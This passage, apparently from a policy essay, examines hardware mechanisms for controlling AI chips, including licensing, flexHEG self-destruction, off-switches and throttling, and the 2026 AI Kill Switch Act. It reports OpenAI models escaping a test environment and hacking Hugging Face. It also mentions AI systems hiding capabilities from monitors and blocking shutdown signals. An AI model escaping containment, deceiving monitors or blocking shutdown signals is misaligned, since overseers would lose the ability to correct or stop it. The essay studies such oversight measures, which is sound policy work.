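O'Grady thought it "very possible" that policymakers would require kill switches, given the CNAS and RAND proposals. In August 2025, CGTN (2025) published a commentary that incorrectly said the bill already provided for a kill switch. Even the bill's original text ordered only a study.

Supporters' writing gives some grounds for the fear. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that location checks would make it harder to divert chips undetected, and suggests that chips could stop operating if they failed one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location data could help with "deactivating" smuggled chips in countries under export controls. Like Sastry and colleagues, they think chipmakers might also use HEMs to enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who connect cheap gaming chips to train AI, although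 that would protect a company's profits rather than national security.

O'Gara and colleagues defend this flexibility. They argue that nobody can predict which rules AI will need and that chips take years to design, so researchers should prepare tools now that governments "can choose to use (or not use)" later. This makes sense as a plan for engineers, but it leaves buyers as unsure of future terms as the CNAS module would.

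Like CNAS, they hope that HEMs could reduce the need for wide export controls. But they concede that governments would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls, and would probably want several layers of defence anyway.

By 2026 at least one proposal aimed to do much more than stop chip smuggling. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China would regulate AI together. Data centres would have to register and submit to inspections. Their chips would eventually carry software that is plainly a kill switch, since either government could use it to halt the chips' work at any time without the other's agreement.

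The blog Astral Codex Ten defended Plan A against critics who had called it an Orwellian dystopia. It compared the plan to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, keep records and accept inspections. These rules annoy doctors and patients, but they have not turned the country into a surveillance state. The post also noted that the Trump administration had imposed several checks on chipmakers' customers in January 2026, and that hardly anyone noticed.

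The comparison is persuasive about registration and inspection, so it helps the case for location checks and audits. It does not really cover the power to halt chips, because no official can make the pills in a pharmacy stop working. The post mentions patients who miss prescriptions "because something went wrong" with the paperwork, and honest chip owners could lose the use of their chips in much the same way if a licence failed to arrive.

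The post concedes, about another part of Plan A, that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it. The same could happen to a chip mechanism safeguarded by independent judges, several signatories and a right of appeal, because a change in the law might remove those safeguards but would leave the hardware in place.

The best reply to the fear of expansion is that a chip limited to signing and returning a ping cannot disable itself until somebody changes its software or hardware. If that change needs new legislation or a public rule, owners at least have a chance to object. This protection is weaker if the chipmaker can quietly push an update, and it does not exist for a chip that already has a licence lock, because officials could change the renewal conditions without touching the chip.

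Lawmakers can also require a way to stop a dangerous AI system without putting it in a chip. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The duty would fall on the developer, not the chipmaker. The bill shows that some members of Congress are willing to require something they call a kill switch.

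### Who controls a machine that somebody else owns?

Castro's objection to a unilateral shutdown by Washington differs from the objections about hackers and outages because it would hold even if the mechanism worked perfectly. Rohlf's comparison with DRM raises the same problem. When a region lock stops a film from playing in the wrong country, the lock is working as designed, but the owner can't watch the film.

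Supporters reply that owners already accept such arrangements. CNAS cites the iPhone's security module and says some chip firms sell operating licences under which they can remotely deactivate certain features. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock extra functions in their processors.

These examples show that the technology is ordinary, but they do less to justify it. A customer whose offline licence lapses may lose the use of the whole chip, while one who declines Intel's offer only goes without an extra function. The iPhone's security module does protect customers, as CNAS says in praising it, but it also keeps owners from installing software that Apple has not approved. People who dislike DRM might well object to the iPhone for that reason.

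CNAS's stronger point is that offline licensing can be "consistent and predictable to the end user". An owner can plan for renewal if the licence covers a known amount of work, but cannot plan for an order that might arrive at any moment. The owner still cannot predict whether the issuer will renew the licence. A contract that limited the grounds for refusal and guaranteed several months' notice would meet much of the objection, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a buyer should simply own the machine.

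Location checks take away much less control from the owner. With a server-timed ping, the owner has to keep some software running and disclose roughly where the chip is, but can otherwise use it freely. DRM restricts what people do with a product, so it is a weak comparison for a ping alone, but a good one if the chip locks itself after failing the check.

### What civil-liberties groups said

Civil-liberties groups have been nearly absent from this argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, do not appear to have taken a public position on AI chip mechanisms. R Street, which favours free markets and limited government, is an exception, but Dalton's subtitle presents the Chip Security Act as a security problem more than a threat to personal freedom.

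What these groups have said about encryption or phones can't be assumed to apply to AI chips, because the chips' owners are mostly companies and knowing which country a data centre is in reveals nothing about the people who use it. That may be why the groups have kept quiet, though they may also have had more urgent work.

Supporters of the mechanisms have made part of the missing argument themselves. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information about chips, and too much power to restrict them, could overreach and infringe on personal freedoms. This warning applies most directly to workload verification and to licences that depend on what a user is computing. A government that could refuse a licence because it disliked a customer's project would have power over speech and research as well as hardware. A newspaper or university that rented the chips might never learn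 why its provider had turned it away.

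## How did proponents rename and redesign their mechanisms?

Between 2024 and 2026, supporters of AI chip mechanisms began to say "on-chip governance" less and "mechanism", "guarantee" and "verification" more. Usually only the name changed, and the options still included a chip that stops working when its licence expires. The clearest redesign was of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). Their designers first wanted a chip to destroy itself if anyone tampered with it, but later made this optional. Other supporters became blunter. In 2025 one engineer called his design an off-switch, and in 2026 two members of Congress put "Kill Switch" in the title of a bill, although the bill concerns AI systems, not chips.

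### From "on-chip governance" to "hardware-enabled mechanisms"

The first two names appeared in January 2024, when CNAS wrote of "on-chip governance" and, ten days later, RAND used "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms". The "kill switch" headlines came in February, so nobody coined "hardware-enabled" in response to them. Researchers went on using both terms, which appear together in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a July survey of research questions. The survey also includes a question about building "self-destruct mechanisms" into chips, a phrase the researchers evidently felt no need to soften.

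By December, CNAS had switched to "hardware-enabled mechanisms" (HEMs), RAND's phrase without the word "governance". Tim Fist co-wrote both CNAS papers, and the second is presented as a summary of the earlier work. The second paper repeats CNAS's January denial about secret monitoring and back doors almost word for word, but refers to "well-designed HEMs" instead of on-chip governance. It still uses the old term in a passage on physical attacks.

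Proponents also kept the shut-off. CNAS's December paper gives three main examples of HEMs. One is offline licensing, under which a chip "throttles or turns off" once it has used up its licence. CNAS had called this an operating licence in January and now used RAND's name for it. The second, "bandwidth bottlenecking", limits fast communication between chips, and the exporter could change the limit after the sale. The third, location verification, is the only one that would not interfere with the customer's work.

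CNAS did change its emphasis between its January and December reports. In January it gave more prominence to the operating licence, though it also argued that broad controls hurt American firms and promised to protect privacy. In December it promised "a Better Balance of Competitiveness, Security, and Privacy" in the subtitle and presented HEMs as a "third path" between blanket export controls and intrusive oversight. It also pointed out that Google uses an HEM to check the chips in its data centres and that many video games use one to prevent cheating. These are fair examples of HEMs, but they are poor evidence about licensing because neither lets an outsider stop a customer's data centre.

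CNAS also softened its policy advice. In January it had wanted a federal working group to get the mechanisms built into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. In December it mainly recommended funding research, developing security standards, and promising to exempt chips with certain features from new export restrictions. It also separated what companies could implement immediately, such as country-level location checks, from mechanisms for "higher-stakes applications" that needed more research.

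The December paper doesn't explain these changes. They may have been a response to Castro, who had attacked the January report in March, but a Washington think tank publishing a month after a presidential election had other reasons to stress competitiveness.

In 2025, proponents chose names that emphasised checking more than control. O'Gara and colleagues put "verifying" in their title, though they kept licensing among their mechanisms. The Chip Security Act introduced the term "chip security mechanism". In this case the substance also changed, because the bill's only immediate requirement was location verification and later drafts added a clause about kill switches. The term is still broad enough to cover an expiring licence.

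### What did "guarantee" mean in August 2024?

The word "guarantee" came from a different project. David "davidad" Dalrymple, of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had developed the original idea, which a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set out in August. A longer interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues (2024), appeared the same month. Petrie had already proposed expiring licences in his firmware design, and Aarne had done so in the January CNAS report.

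They wanted rival governments to be able to agree on limits for AI, such as a maximum size for training runs, without having to find a referee they all trusted. The chips would enforce the agreement themselves. The main design worked as follows:

1. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, smaller chip called the secure processor.
2. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the secure processor, which compares them with a set of rules in its firmware.
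3. If a job would break a rule, the secure processor blocks it.
4. Authorised parties can change the rules by signing a firmware update. The secure processor accepts it only if enough of them have signed.
5. If the owner does not install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, the secure processor can stop the AI chip.
6. If sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip.

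The memo's first requirement is that nobody should be able to bypass the checks without leaving the device "permanently inoperable". Petrie and colleagues suggested scattering thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches through the chip that, once set, would permanently break its circuits. They also suggested nanothermite, a reactive material that would destroy the chip with heat, but warned that it might complicate manufacturing and raise safety concerns. They acknowledged that self-destruction might be unnecessary in some situations if inspectors could detect the tampering afterwards.

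The "guarantee" in this proposal assures other governments that the owner cannot use the chip to break the rules, even if preventing that requires disabling the chip completely. A buyer might instead take the word to mean that the chip will keep working.

The flexHEG memo suggests setting off the nanothermite when a chip loses power, as well as when someone breaks in. A circuit would need power to hold the nanothermite back, so chips would need power even during shipment, much as frozen food needs refrigeration. An owner who left chips in a warehouse until their batteries ran out could lose all of them without tampering with any.

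False alarms could be expensive too. The interim report calls for a "tolerable" rate but gives no figure. If 0.1% of the chips destroyed themselves by mistake each year, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose ten, worth about $400,000 at $40,000 each. A large company could probably absorb that loss, but it would be less tolerant if one faulty batch of sensors disabled a whole cluster.

Self-destruction is harsher than an expired licence because no new licence can revive the chip. But it is less clearly a kill switch, since sensors inside the enclosure would trigger it without an order from outside. The compulsory update fits the label better, because whoever signs the updates could stop a chip by withholding the next one.

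### Who could change the rules, and what would they learn?

Suppose ten governments are allowed to sign updates and seven signatures are enough. No single government could impose a rule, but any four could eventually stop all the chips by refusing to sign, as with jointly signed licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could always return to a permanently approved baseline, perhaps one that limits only the size of a cluster. A company might then have to abandon a very large training run but could continue with smaller jobs. This would protect owners more concretely than anything in CNAS's January recommendations.

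The quorum might not be stable, though, because each update could change the list of signatories and the number of votes required. Seven governments could in principle use one update to remove the other three.

The privacy protections were more thorough. The device would never "phone home", or report to an outside party, without the owner's permission and review. The design and the rules would be open source, and owners could compile the firmware from the public code. They could also keep the chips off the internet and carry updates in by hand. If engineers could make all this work, it would address most of the worry about spyware and much of the worry about backdoors. The worry about kill switches would remain, because a chip that reports nothing can still stop working when its authorization expires.

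Petrie and colleagues admit that governments could in principle use the mechanisms for more efficient mass surveillance and control. They argue that a determined government could do much the same by selling AI chips only to licensed cloud companies and ordering those companies to monitor their customers. This is true within a government's own country, but it has less power over cloud companies abroad, and the flexHEG was meant for international agreements.

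### Why did the designers change flexHEG in 2025?

The first part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a three-part series by the same four authors, is dated April 2025. The series renamed the secure processor the "guarantee processor", although its job was much the same. Other changes affected the design.

| | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone breaks into the enclosure | The device erases its secrets and disables the AI chip for good | The device erases its secrets; disabling the chip for good is optional |
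| Rules that the chip enforces | The core of the design | Optional; an owner may use the device only to prove claims |
| Who can change the rules | A quorum of authorised parties | Anyone from the owner alone to a quorum of states |
| Registers and inspections of chips | The memo says they would be unnecessary | Probably necessary for early versions |
| Updates stop arriving | The chip may stop or return to a baseline | The same, if the device requires updates |

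An appendix gives the authors' reasons. Dalrymple's original vision was a flawless device that enforced agreed rules by itself, so that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The authors had come to doubt that anyone could build this soon. A chip cannot observe a user's intentions, and nobody can define "safe" precisely enough for it to check. Until wide use had shown that the physical defences worked, inspectors would have to look at the devices, which would require a register of owners and locations. Governments might also see binding rules inside their chips as a violation of their sovereignty.

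There is no good evidence that the label caused the redesign. The appendix's point about sovereignty resembles Castro's argument about foreign buyers, but the appendix does not mention Castro or the "kill switch" headlines, and most of the reasons it gives are technical.

The proponents also gave up a protection that buyers would have valued. In the original vision, permanent rules would have limited what future rules could do, for example by preventing an update that made chips report to the authorities. Engineers would have had to define ideas such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language and then write firmware that nobody could ever correct. The proponents thought this infeasible for early versions. Buyers of a device that must accept updates therefore cannot be sure that a later update will not add a kill switch.

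Their preferred alternative is a device that only verifies claims, perhaps with some commitments the owner has chosen to make, and accepts no forced updates. They argue that a device used only for verification would give governments no new coercive power. A government could still punish a company that refused to supply proof, but not by stopping the chip.

The same report covers much harsher settings. An authority could require an unexpired licence for any use of the device, which the report calls "effectively a remote off-switch". It considers licence expiry the only reliable way to build one. With region locking, whoever ran the landmark servers could also disable a device by ignoring its pings. To prevent this, the report suggests anonymous pings and landmarks in several countries. It also says that export rules could require "bricking" a chip if a government tried to seize it.

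By 2025, a buyer could learn less about the device from its name, because a flexHEG might be controlled only by its owner or might stop working without a licence from a foreign government.

The rest of the series is largely about whether rivals could trust the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the guarantee processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties could make them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider putting a guarantee processor from each of two rival blocs in every device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%, but if either bloc tried to exploit a backdoor in its own processor, the other bloc's processor would interfere.

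It would also make the device easier to stop, because if one bloc's processor deliberately gave a wrong answer, the outputs would differ and the chip would lock. The 2024 interim report had suggested a partial remedy, in which three processors vote and two can overrule the third. That would work against a single saboteur, provided both blocs trusted the supplier of the third processor.

### Petrie's "off-switch"

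In September 2025, a few weeks after Nvidia condemned kill switches, Petrie used much plainer language in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He described the firmware design he had called "offline licensing" in 2024 as "a firmware-based off-switch", although the design had not changed.

In the new paper, Petrie replaced the firmware version's single security system, which a skilled attacker might defeat, with thousands of security blocks, each controlling a simple operation such as addition or data routing. When the chip powers on, each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that number, and the block then meters the chip's work much as the firmware design did. A copied licence is useless because every block requires a different number each time.

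The owner would depend heavily on the authoriser. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, so a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 20 million licences a day. Computers could easily handle that, but a long interruption in the supply of licences would stop the whole data centre. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to repair a connection or bring in new licences on a storage device.

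Losing the signing keys would be worse. Petrie writes that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips "would be permanently disabled", and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. The chip's half of each key pair would be wired into its circuits, which makes it hard to tamper with but also means that nobody could replace a lost key. Whoever held the matching private key would keep control of the chip, even if a later owner or government objected.

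Petrie does not address who should authorise chips, beyond mentioning domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as possibilities. His off-switch is named more openly than most versions of flexHEG. It is also stricter, because his main design has no baseline that lets small jobs continue.

Ansari, who was assessing which mechanisms are feasible, calls the blocks "hardware kill switches". The name seems accurate, since the blocks exist to let someone else withdraw permission to use the chip.

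### Is throttling an alternative to a kill switch?

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a July paper from Princeton, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing a chip's AI work by degrees instead of using a full-chip "kill switch", which they consider too blunt. They worry mainly about an AI model that misbehaves on an honest owner's chip. If nobody is sure that the model is dangerous, shutting down the chip is too drastic, because other programs may be using it.

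They tested the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, by restricting its memory system. Language models first process the prompt, then generate the answer piece by piece. Reducing the capacity of the chip's shared fast memory to one-eighth cut the speed of prompt processing by up to 80% and barely affected generation. Making that memory eight times slower to respond had the opposite effect, cutting the speed of generation by 80% and barely affecting prompt processing. Six ordinary programs, including graphics and scientific ones, mostly slowed far less. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, or 80 microseconds assuming one billion cycles a second.

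These results support the claim that throttling can be selective, at least in simulation. But the mechanism is still a kill switch in the broad sense, because someone other than the operator could use it to slow the chip. It differs in degree from the RAND scheme, which cuts performance to 1%. A chip that normally processes 1,000 requests an hour would process 200 after an 80% cut, but only 10 under the RAND scheme.

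The paper is less settled on what would trigger the throttling. The trigger could be a detector on the chip, which would require a much better understanding of how AI models work, or a signed message from a trusted authority. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI model or a hostile person might block the message, and the chip would then presumably stay at full speed. Petrie chose expiring permissions to avoid this problem. A signed message makes more sense in a data centre whose owner wants to cooperate than on a smuggled chip.

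The distinction between throttling and a kill switch was not firm even within the team. One of the techniques came from co-author Lauren Malek's undergraduate thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The term "kill switch" appears only in the bill's short title. The rest of the bill uses the terms "shutdown capability" and "graduated deployment-corrections framework".

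The bill would apply to companies that offer a large AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A system counts as large if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. When writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider milder measures, such as throttling, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

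The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include a system hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism, even if nobody is hurt. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that an incident must already have happened, but broader in that the incident need not be catastrophic.

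Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence could also give such orders, but the bill would only require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult them.

The government would order the company to carry out the shut-off and would have no switch of its own. It could fine the company up to $20 million a day for refusing. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court. The CNAS recommendations of January 2024 had offered chip owners no such appeal.

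A company could probably comply with the bill using its existing software and data-centre controls. The bill would do little about someone who privately trains a model on smuggled chips, the kind of user CNAS and RAND wanted to stop.

The sponsors were responding to a different problem. Earlier that summer, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* cites the incident in announcing that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed the bill. The group's president, Brad Carson, said that advanced models should never be deployed "without a reliable off switch". In August, Lieu told CNBC that Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

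Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, defended the label by arguing that kill switches are ordinary. He wrote that factories, subways and jet skis have them, and that the iPhone does too, because an owner can erase a stolen one remotely. A year earlier, Nvidia's David Reber had cited the same phone feature as harmless because the user controls it. User control also makes Lieu's examples a weak defence of his bill, since a jet ski's rider, not a federal official, normally works the switch. His comparison with food recalls is better, because the government orders a recall and a company has to carry it out.

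He also argued that the US government was already shutting down AI systems by cruder means. In June 2026, he wrote, a Commerce Department export control directive led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. If so, the government did this without a special chip or a "kill switch" law.

The label probably suits Lieu's purpose better than a chipmaker's. Voters who hear about an AI kill switch are likely to picture a dangerous machine being turned off, while a foreign company buying chips is likely to picture its own data centre being turned off. Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring AI companies to maintain a shutdown capability, but he does not name the pollster or give the wording of the question. No public poll seems to have tested the term itself or measured support for building the same power into chips.
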